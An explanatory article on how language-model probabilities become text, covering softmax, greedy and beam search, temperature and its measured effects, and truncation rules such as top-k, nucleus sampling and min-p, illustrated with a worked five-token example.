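# Sampling Truncation and Reweighting for Controlling Language Model Outputs

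## How a language model's probabilities become text

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A separate procedure, called the sampling rule or decoding method, picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the text ends. Commercial systems let users adjust this procedure through settings such as temperature and top-p. The same network can produce dull, varied or unreadable text depending on these settings. Because the sampling rule acts after training, anyone with access to the probabilities can change the output without altering the network.

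Researchers first studied sampling rules to get readable prose out of models that had only learned to predict text. Most models that people now talk to have had further training on human preferences, so researchers have also asked how much of that training's effect a sampling rule can imitate, strengthen or reverse. Both lines of research use the same few definitions.

### From scores to the probability of a response

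The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. For each token v the network computes a raw score z_v, the logit. It does so, as Aboulalaâ explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), by condensing the text so far into one long vector and taking the inner product of that vector with another one that belongs to the token. Logits can be any real numbers, so a further step, the softmax function, has to turn them into probabilities:

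p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every score positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, even if it would be absurd in context. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit changes nothing, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

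Consider a vocabulary of just five tokens, A to E, with logits 2.81, 2.12, 1.61, 0.85 and 0. Their exponentials are about 16.7, 8.3, 5.0, 2.3 and 1.0, which sum to 33.3, and the softmax gives

A 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15, D 0.07, E 0.03.

This five-token example is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows most of the effects that sampling rules have on a real vocabulary.

A complete text from the model, up to and including a special end-of-text token, is a response. Its probability comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the next-token probabilities along the way:

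P(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

The bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the tokens before it and on the user's prompt, which the notation leaves out. If the model gives A a probability of 0.50 as the first token, B a probability of 0.40 after A, and the end token a probability of 0.20 after "A B", the response "A B" has probability 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.04. In practice, the probability of a text has to be calculated token by token, because nobody could list a probability for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ points out.

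### Sampling, greedy decoding and beam search

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to draw each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Researchers call this plain, pure or ancestral sampling. The computer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities, then draws a uniform random number and picks the token whose piece contains it. In the five-token example, A gets the piece from 0 to 0.50, B from 0.50 to 0.75, C from 0.75 to 0.90, D from 0.90 to 0.97 and E the rest, so a draw of 0.83 yields C. By the chain rule, sampling one token at a time in this way produces each whole response y with exactly probability P(y), which no other method discussed here does.

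Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it involves no chance. The resulting response is not necessarily the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.50 or B with probability 0.25, and the most probable second token has probability 0.30 after A and 0.90 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a pair with probability 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, while the best pair starting with B has probability 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225.

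Beam search reduces this risk. It keeps a fixed number of partial responses (the beam width). At each step, it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary and keeps only the most probable results. A width of 2 is enough to find the better pair above, but beam search can still miss the most probable response overall. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend it for tasks such as translation and summarization, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable. They consider it less suited to dialogue or stories. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had dropped it altogether by 2026.

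### Measuring spread and distance

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

For the five tokens the terms are 0.347, 0.347, 0.285, 0.186 and 0.105, and the entropy is 1.27 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be zero if A had probability 1, and would reach its maximum for five options, ln 5 = 1.61, if each token had probability 0.20. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text. It can be read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. Tokens drawn repeatedly from the five-token distribution have a perplexity of about e^1.27 ≈ 3.6.

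Entropy also shows that greedy text is statistically unusual. In a long series of draws from the example, the average of −ln p settles near the entropy, 1.27. Greedy decoding always picks A, so its average is 0.69. Ten A's in a row are more probable than any other particular series of ten, but their probability is only 0.50^10, or 1 in 1,024, so a sampler will seldom produce them.

To compare two distributions p and q, the literature mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between them:

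KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

Let p be the five-token distribution and q the uniform one, with 0.20 for each token. Then KL(p‖q) = 0.458 + 0.056 − 0.043 − 0.073 − 0.057 = 0.34 nats. Swapping the arguments gives a different value, KL(q‖p) = 0.42 nats. If a token has zero probability under q but not under p, KL(p‖q) is infinite, so this direction is useless for judging any rule that bans tokens outright.

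Total variation distance has neither complication. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

For the same pair this is ½ (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.17) = 0.35. This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of tokens. The set {A, B} has this difference, with probability 0.75 under p and 0.40 under q. Some papers, including *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), leave out the factor ½, so their distances are twice as large.

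### The degeneration problem

Even when a model has learned which texts are probable, the text it rates most probable can be very poor, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents (up to 40 tokens each) and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each of several methods. They then computed the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 itself and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times.

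| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy continuations got stuck in repetition. The last column makes beam search look better than it is. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the lower repetition at larger widths mostly to shorter outputs, and at widths of 64 and above GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search at width 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

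Plain sampling hardly ever looped, but its text drifted into nonsense. In its story, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". If GPT-2 had modeled human writing perfectly, its samples would have had the same average perplexity as human text. Their perplexity was 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so the gap is the model's error. Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of it to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each get a tiny probability and together get too much. Small errors of this kind accumulate. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, so the chance of avoiding them for 500 tokens is 0.97^500, or about 2 in 10 million. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for the next one.

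The table suggests that a better search would not have fixed maximization. Beam search had already found text far more probable than what people write. Its perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to a typical token probability of about two thirds, against one in twelve for human text, and a more thorough search would have widened that gap. Loops were also self-reinforcing, because GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. This held for the vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens at each step.

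They also conjectured that the cause is that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps leaving the high-probability path. They thought larger models trained in the same way would be unlikely to fix the problem. Later evidence is mixed. The figures in the table come from a 2019 model without any training on human preferences. Looping became less severe as models grew and the data for instruction training improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. With greedy or near-greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%.

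Pipis and colleagues attribute looping more to errors in learning than to the nature of language. One of their small "student" models looped in 30% of responses, while the larger "teacher" model whose outputs it had learned from looped in only 4%. A perfect student would have matched its teacher. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step with probability 0.7 and restates something known with probability 0.3. A student that cannot distinguish the useful step from four other candidates does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Restating is then the most probable option, so a greedy decoder always chooses it. This is good evidence that looping does not come only from patterns in human prose, though the evidence is from mathematical reasoning, while Holtzman and colleagues studied web text. Closed models loop less often, but *Circular Reasoning* (2026)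 still reports loop rates above 15% on numerical problems for most of those it covers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus 4.1 series as exceptions.

The opposite failure has declined further, at least on short tasks. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compared decoding methods on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For six open models whose accuracy was robust to added randomness, no rule for discarding unlikely tokens improved on sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust, scoring 8 points lower on the multiple-choice questions with unaltered probabilities than with a less random setting. Each test used only 50 questions, with answers a few hundred tokens long, so the result does not carry over to stories or essays. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid,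 2026) found that GPT-2 still writes coherently only within a narrow band of settings between repetition and incoherence, and that for some prompts no such band exists.

### Sampling adaptors

A prior model is a language model before it is trained on human preferences. The aligned model is the same model after that training, which makes responses that people rate highly more probable. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms, and it uses one common form to describe the rules that can be applied to either model.

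That form is the sampling adaptor. At each step a transform γ turns the next-token probabilities into a list of non-negative numbers, and a second operation rescales the list so that it sums to one:

p̃(v) = γ(p)(v) / Σ_u γ(p)(u)

The next token is then a random draw from p̃. This is plain sampling if γ changes nothing, and greedy decoding if γ keeps only the largest entry. If γ changes only E in the five-token example, setting it to zero, the remaining numbers sum to 0.97, and dividing by 0.97 gives A 0.515, B 0.258, C 0.155 and D 0.072. These four probabilities grow by the same factor, so A stays twice as probable as B. Beam search does not fit this form because it compares partial responses with each other instead of choosing a distribution for the next token.

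*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) treats the choice of a next-token distribution as an optimization problem. The score of a distribution q is the average logit of its tokens, weighted by their probabilities under q, plus the entropy of q. In the five-token example, putting all the probability on A scores 2.81 + 0 = 2.81. The softmax probabilities have a lower average logit, 2.24, but an entropy of 1.27, for a total of 3.51, which is the highest possible score. Temperature is the weight on the entropy term, and each weight has its own optimal distribution. A weight of 0 gives greedy decoding, a weight of 1 gives the softmax probabilities above, and other positive weights give the rest of the family.

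## Temperature

Temperature, written T, is a positive number by which the sampling rule divides every logit before applying the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

A value below 1 widens the gaps between logits, and a value above 1 narrows them. The same distribution also follows directly from the probabilities. exp(z_v / T) equals exp(z_v) raised to the power 1/T, and p(v) differs from exp(z_v) only by a factor that all tokens share. That factor cancels, which leaves

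p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

Temperature is therefore a sampling adaptor whose transform γ raises each probability to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities of the five tokens in the running example become 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. Dividing these values by their sum, 0.3408, gives the second row below. At T = 2 the transform takes square roots.

| T | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) |
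|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

Temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If token A is twice as probable as token B at T = 1, it is four times as probable at T = 0.5 and 1.41 times as probable at T = 2. The order of the tokens never changes, because the larger of two positive numbers stays larger under any positive power. No token's probability reaches zero, so temperature can make an absurd token rarer but cannot rule it out.

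As T approaches 0, the probability of every token except the most likely one approaches 0, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. If two tokens tie for most likely, the probability of each approaches 1/2. As T grows, the exponent 1/T approaches 0 and the distribution approaches uniform.

A modest rise in temperature can make fluent text incoherent, because it moves probability to the long tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose that at T = 1, ten sensible tokens share 97% of the probability equally, and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 3% equally. The unsuitable tokens together hold 0.02% at T = 0.7, 33% at T = 1.3, and 63% at T = 1.5. Even at T = 1.3, each unsuitable token is thousands of times less probable than a sensible one, but their combined probability is large because there are so many of them.

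### Temperature as a weight on entropy

The description of temperature as the weight on entropy in an optimization problem takes only a few lines to prove. For any distribution q over the vocabulary, let

F(q) = Σ q(v) ln p(v) + T × H(q)

This is the score that Ji and colleagues maximize, with the average log-probability in place of the average logit, which shifts every score by the same constant. Writing out the entropy and collecting terms gives

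F(q) = T ln Z − T × KL(q‖p_T), with Z = Σ p(u)^(1/T)

The KL divergence is the only term that depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_T, so p_T is the only distribution that maximizes F. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

In the example at T = 2, the distribution in the table scores 1.42, compared with 1.27 for the model's unaltered probabilities, 1.19 for the uniform distribution and −0.69 for greedy decoding. Temperature gives the best compromise between probability and variety for a single token. This is not guaranteed for whole responses, because applying temperature at every step differs from raising the probabilities of complete texts to the power 1/T.

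### Variation at temperature 0

Dividing by zero is impossible, so software decodes greedily when T = 0. Greedy decoding involves no random choices, yet the same prompt can still produce different responses. Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and a footnote in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) attributes the variation to finite precision.

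Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Each logit results from many such sums. Servers process several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change how the hardware groups the additions. La Rosa, whose server handled up to eight requests at once, recorded every random seed but still describes the runs as not exactly reproducible.

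The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when the two highest logits are equal or nearly equal. Rounding can then determine which token is chosen, and because that token becomes part of the context, everything after it may change too. Near-ties also matter at temperatures just above zero. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, sampled stories at T = 0.001 and got two different ones. A near-tie would explain this. At that temperature, if two tokens' logits differ by 0.001, the lower one still has a 27% chance of being chosen over the other.

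### Problem solving

Average accuracy often changes little between temperatures of 0 and 1. In 2024, Renze and Guven tested nine models on multiple-choice problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.6 and found no statistically significant differences between 0 and 1. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this result but objects that none of the nine was a reasoning model and that averaging over prompting techniques could have hidden some effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found little difference. Four open models with 31 to 120 billion parameters answered 1,094 questions at T = 0 and at T = 1, with all other settings fixed, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points.

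Some models are more sensitive to temperature than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports the success rates of six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The rates for two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. When the other four answered without reasoning first, they did worse as temperature rose, and the weakest, ministral-3 with 14 billion parameters, fell from 54% to 42%.

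Above T = 1, the differences become much larger. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six of La Rosa's thirteen open models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because more of their responses ran into the length limit or never stated an answer. The share of such responses rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. For three of the six, the responses that did finish were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding.

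This pattern is consistent with errors coming from the tail of the distribution, since a longer answer gives more chances to draw a bad token. On school mathematics, where answers were about half as long, only two of the thirteen models lost much accuracy. Training also matters. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. La Rosa's MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, but Llama-3.1-8B also lost more accuracy than two more robust models on a second set covering all fourteen subject categories. Robustness has limits too, since all three models that La Rosa tested up to T = 2.0 eventually fell to less than half their T = 0.7 accuracy.

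Temperature can have large effects on individual questions even when average success stays flat. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and puzzles about what characters believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. Apart from numerical noise, a model at T = 0 either always or never solves a given question. Nearly all the curves of success rate against temperature had a single peak. Some started at 100% and declined as temperature rose, while others started at zero, rose to a peak and then declined.

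Suppose greedy decoding always solves one question and never solves another, while sampling at T = 1 solves them with probability 0.90 and 0.05 per attempt. With a single attempt at each question, average success differs little between the two settings, at 50% for T = 0 and 47.5% for T = 1. With twenty attempts, at least one of which must be right, T = 0 still gives 50%. At T = 1, the first question is almost certain to be solved and the second has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance, for an average of 82%.

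The best temperature therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of solving it, which is about 20 for the second question above. The choice of temperature mainly affects questions whose hardness is close to the number of attempts, because much easier questions get solved at almost any reasonable temperature and much harder ones at none.

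The attempts can also be spread over several temperatures. If two questions have different best temperatures, splitting the attempts between those temperatures leaves only half of them at the right setting for each question. Splitting helps only if a compromise temperature has less than half the success rate of the best one. Orly and colleagues found that the ideal mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of the gain vanished once they tuned a single temperature to the number of attempts. All of this assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer, for example by running a program against tests.

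### Is temperature a creativity setting?

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the common idea that temperature is what makes a model creative. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0, and 36 people rated the stories on five-point scales. For each unit of temperature, novelty, defined as difference from the greedy story, rose by 0.31 points, and difficulty in following the story rose by 0.24. Over the full range, novelty therefore rose by about 0.6 points and difficulty by about 0.5. Temperature had no significant effect on ratings of how typical the texts were as stories or how well their sentences held together.

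Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how much each differed in meaning from the story produced by greedy decoding. The ranges of these differences overlapped heavily across temperatures. Higher temperatures produced variety in fewer samples, but they did not produce stories of a clearly different kind. The evidence comes from one prompt and 31 rated stories. It also probably understates the damage at high temperatures, because the model could choose only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step.

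Results are worse without that safeguard. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B respond to 500 creative prompts at T = 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two other language models ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity. One ranked the T = 1.5 response last for 499 prompts, and the other did so for all 500. At T = 1.5, 88% of the sampled tokens were outside the model's 200 most probable tokens. At T = 0.8, only 0.09% were outside the top 100.

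The comparison between the two lower temperatures is more informative about creativity, since both produced readable text. One judge ranked T = 0.8 first on 293 prompts and T = 0.3 first on 217, counting ties for both, and the other ranked them first on 321 and 248. Three human raters ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts and saw practically no difference. They had helped write the paper, though they did not know which temperature had produced which text. All the judges had instructions to penalize incoherence. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of La Rosa's fragile models, so a more robust model might stay coherent at higher temperatures.

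Results for other tasks are mixed, and the effects are mostly small:

- In *LLM Discussion* (2024), raising T from 0 to 2 made lists of unusual uses for everyday objects more diverse but no more creative by the scores, and nonsense appeared from 1.6 upward.
- *CreativityPrism* (2025) reports little influence on short-story scores for two open models, and slightly better results at higher temperatures on a separate measure called the Creativity Index.
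- In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025), setting both temperature and top-p to their maximum raised the scores of two models and lowered those of two others.
- *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) compares T = 0.4 with T = 1.0 on tasks that reward inventive but defensible ideas, and finds the overall balance between innovation and factual accuracy largely stable.

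This is unsurprising given the formula, because temperature doesn't change how the model ranks tokens, only how often sampling picks one below the top. It applies equally to every token, whether the choice is between two plots or between a correct and an incorrect verb ending. "Variety setting" would be a better name. Variety can still help a writer who asks for twenty drafts and keeps the best, much as it helps a programmer who can test twenty solutions, but the studies above mostly scored responses one at a time.

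### What providers allow

Default temperatures differ widely. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 1.0 in the programming documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.6 in the configuration of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Mistral recommended 0.15 for its instruction-following models.

Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. In its *Release Notes* for August 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept either temperature or top-p but not both, and it applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and the Opus models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default. Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and recommends steering the newer models through prompts instead.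 *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* left DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, out of its temperature comparison because the model did not support the setting either. Users who want to choose a temperature need a model that still accepts one or whose weights they can run on their own hardware.

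## Truncation rules: top-k, nucleus sampling and their successors

Unlike temperature, truncation rules ban tokens outright. At each step, such a rule selects a set S of tokens to keep, gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

p̃(v) = p(v) / Z for v in S, and 0 for all other tokens

Z is the retained mass, the total probability of the tokens in S before rescaling. It also determines how far the rule moves the distribution. The total variation distance between p̃ and p is 1 − Z, and KL(p̃‖p) is −ln Z.

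*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts roughly a dozen such rules in use, which differ only in how they choose S. The table defines eleven of them. H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, p_max the highest probability and z_max the highest logit. σ is the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary, and R is the highest logit minus the lowest.

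| Rule | Tokens kept | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | the k most probable | k = 10 to 100 |
| Top-p (nucleus) | the smallest number of most probable tokens whose total is at least p | p = 0.9 to 0.99 |
| ε-sampling | p(v) > ε | ε = 0.0003 to 0.002 |
| η-sampling | p(v) > min(ε, √ε × e^(−H)) | ε = 0.0009 to 0.004 |
| Min-p | p(v) ≥ b × p_max | b = 0.05 to 0.1 |
| p-less | p(v) ≥ Σ p(u)² | none |
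| Locally typical | tokens in order of the distance between −ln p(v) and H, until their total is at least τ | τ = 0.2, or 0.9 to 0.95 |
| Top-H | the most probable, as long as their entropy after rescaling is at most αH | α = 0.4 |
| Mirostat | the K most probable, with K varying to hold perplexity near a target | target 5.0 |
| Top-nσ | z(v) ≥ z_max − nσ | n = 1 |
| Min-k | the K most probable, where K is the larger of τ/R (rounded down) and the rank i with the largest (z_i − z_(i+1)) / (iR) | τ = 3.0 |

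In the min-k row, z_i is the i-th highest logit. The five-token example needs harsher settings than a real vocabulary for some of these rules, because even its least likely token has a probability of 0.03. ε- and η-sampling with ε = 0.0009 would keep all five tokens. The other rules, apart from Mirostat, whose K depends on earlier tokens, give these results:

| Rule | Tokens kept | Retained mass |
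|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | 0.75 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | A, B, C | 0.90 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0.97 |
| p-less | A | 0.50 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | B | 0.25 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | A | 0.50 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | A, B | 0.75 |
| Min-k, τ = 3.0 | A | 0.50 |

Top-k keeps A and B and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p adds tokens from the most probable downward until their total reaches its target of 0.85. The running totals are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, so it stops after C. Min-p has a threshold of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so it keeps A through D and removes E.

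### A fixed number or a fixed share

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used top-k with k = 10 to generate 150-word stories. Beam search tended to produce short, generic sentences, and restricting random sampling to ten candidates reduced the risk that a very unlikely word would spoil the rest of a story. Larger values of k later became common, but values above 100 were still rare when Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling.

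"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" criticized top-k sampling because the number of sensible next words varies from step to step. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of words would fit, but a large k lets in unsuitable words when only a few would fit, and rescaling raises their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, so the number of tokens varies. With GPT-2, this set usually contained between one and a thousand tokens.

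Two invented distributions over 50,000 tokens show where each approach fails. In the peaked one, a single token has probability 0.96, three other suitable tokens have 0.01 each, and 49,996 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. In the flat one, 2,000 suitable tokens share 0.97 equally and 48,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.03. An ideal rule would keep 4 tokens in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

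| Rule | Kept, peaked | Kept, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1 | 1,959 |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 4 | 0 |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 | 2,000 |

Top-k errs in both cases, but its error is larger in the flat one. In the peaked case, it keeps 46 unsuitable tokens with a combined probability of about 1 in 100,000. In the flat case, it excludes 1,950 suitable tokens and raises the probability of each of the remaining 50 by a factor of about 41.

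Top-p works well when the distribution is flat but fails when it is peaked. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) give examples in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. For a document that starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large assigns "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 allows no other continuation. After "My name", the word "is" also gets 0.96, so top-p excludes "was" and "'s". In general, top-p can remove a token with a probability of almost 1 − p because more probable tokens already add up to p. With p = 0.95, that is almost 0.05, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000, where the average is 0.00002.

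In practice, distributions are usually peaked. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, recorded how many tokens each rule kept while ten open models wrote long texts. At T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens but a mean of 73, so a minority of very flat steps accounts for most of the mean. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, used five open models to apply the rules to human-written books, encyclopedia articles and news. Although top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 behave in opposite ways at individual steps, both retained 92% of the probability on average, with 50 and 86 tokens respectively.

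### A minimum probability for each token

The most direct remedy for the "Donald" problem is ε-sampling, which keeps only tokens whose own probability is above a fixed threshold. Hewitt and colleagues introduced it as a step towards η-sampling. With a threshold of 0.0003, it allows additional words after "My name". No other rule can retain more probability with the same average number of tokens, because swapping a kept token for a banned one always loses probability. In measurements by Garcés Arias and colleagues, ε = 0.0009 retained 94% of the probability with an average of 44 tokens. Both top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 retained less probability with more tokens.

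A fixed threshold fails when the distribution is flat. After the single word "The", GPT-2 spreads probability over so many words that top-p keeps more than ten thousand, each with a small probability. In the invented flat distribution, every suitable token has a probability of 0.000485, so none reaches the threshold of 0.0009 and the set is empty. A program needs a fallback for this case. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) uses the most probable token, so its version of ε-sampling can turn into greedy decoding at the steps with the most plausible tokens.

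η-sampling lowers the threshold at such steps. The quantity e^(−H) is the probability that each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy, and the rule bans a token only if it falls below both ε and √ε times this quantity. With ε = 0.0009, √ε is 0.03, so the entropy term takes over once H exceeds 3.5 nats, the entropy of about 33 equally likely options. The flat distribution has an entropy of 7.83 nats, which lowers the threshold to about 0.000012. That separates the suitable tokens from the unsuitable ones, which have a probability of 0.0000006 each. Hewitt and colleagues derive both thresholds from a theory in which a model's output mixes the true distribution with a thin, nearly uniform layer of smoothing.

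*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents min-p, a rule developed mainly for high temperatures. Min-p sets its threshold in proportion to the probability of the most likely token, to allow many options when probability is spread out and few when it is concentrated. Researchers still dispute how much it improves on other rules. In the flat distribution, the threshold is 0.0000485, and all 2,000 suitable tokens pass. In the peaked one, it is 0.096, so min-p is even stricter than top-p with p = 0.95. Min-p would ban an alternative to "Trump" with a probability of 9%, if there were one, whereas top-p at that setting never bans a token with a probability above 5%.

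Nguyen and colleagues regard this strictness as an advantage, because a confident model is often reproducing a fact or a name from earlier in a story. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it removes legitimate variety. Each view is right in some contexts, since several first names could follow "My name is" but only one next digit is correct in the answer to a sum. A rule that uses only the probabilities cannot distinguish a rare valid word from a rare mistake.

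The p-less rule has no parameter to set. Roush and colleagues describe it as keeping every token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws from the distribution give the same token. The rule is strict because this threshold, Σ p(u)², is also the average probability of a token drawn from the distribution. The most probable token always survives, since Σ p(u)² ≤ p_max × Σ p(u) = p_max. In the five-token example the threshold is 0.34, so only A passes.

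### Entropy and perplexity as targets

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) draws on research on human communication, which finds that speakers tend to avoid words that carry very much or very little information. A word's information content is −ln p(v), and its expected value for the next token is the entropy H. In human-written reference texts for three generation tasks, the information content of most words was close to the entropy a language model computed at that point. The paper's rule therefore ranks tokens by how close their information content is to H, so it can reject a token for being too predictable as well as too surprising.

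In the five-token example, H is 1.27, and the information contents of A, B and C are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.90. B is closest to H, at a distance of 0.12, followed by A at 0.58 and C at 0.63. B's probability of 0.25 already satisfies τ = 0.2, so the rule always picks B and excludes A, the most probable token.

Locally typical sampling mostly loses this distinctive behavior when τ is high. With τ = 0.9, the set must contain nearly all of the probability, so it can rarely leave out a likely token. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that this setting kept 91 tokens on average and retained 92% of the probability, almost the same as nucleus (top-p) sampling with p = 0.9. With τ = 0.2, it kept 8 tokens and retained only 46%. A comparison with nucleus sampling that uses only τ = 0.9 or above therefore tests two rules that behave in much the same way.

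Top-H limits the entropy of the truncated distribution to a fraction α of the original entropy. With α = 0.4, the limit in the five-token example is 0.51 nats. Keeping both A and B, rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33, would give an entropy of 0.64 nats, so Top-H keeps only A. The limit is severe for flat distributions. If m tokens are equally likely, their entropy is ln m, and Top-H keeps about m^0.4 of them, or 15 out of 1,000. In the flat distribution above, it would keep 22 of the 2,000 suitable tokens, fewer than top-k with k = 50.

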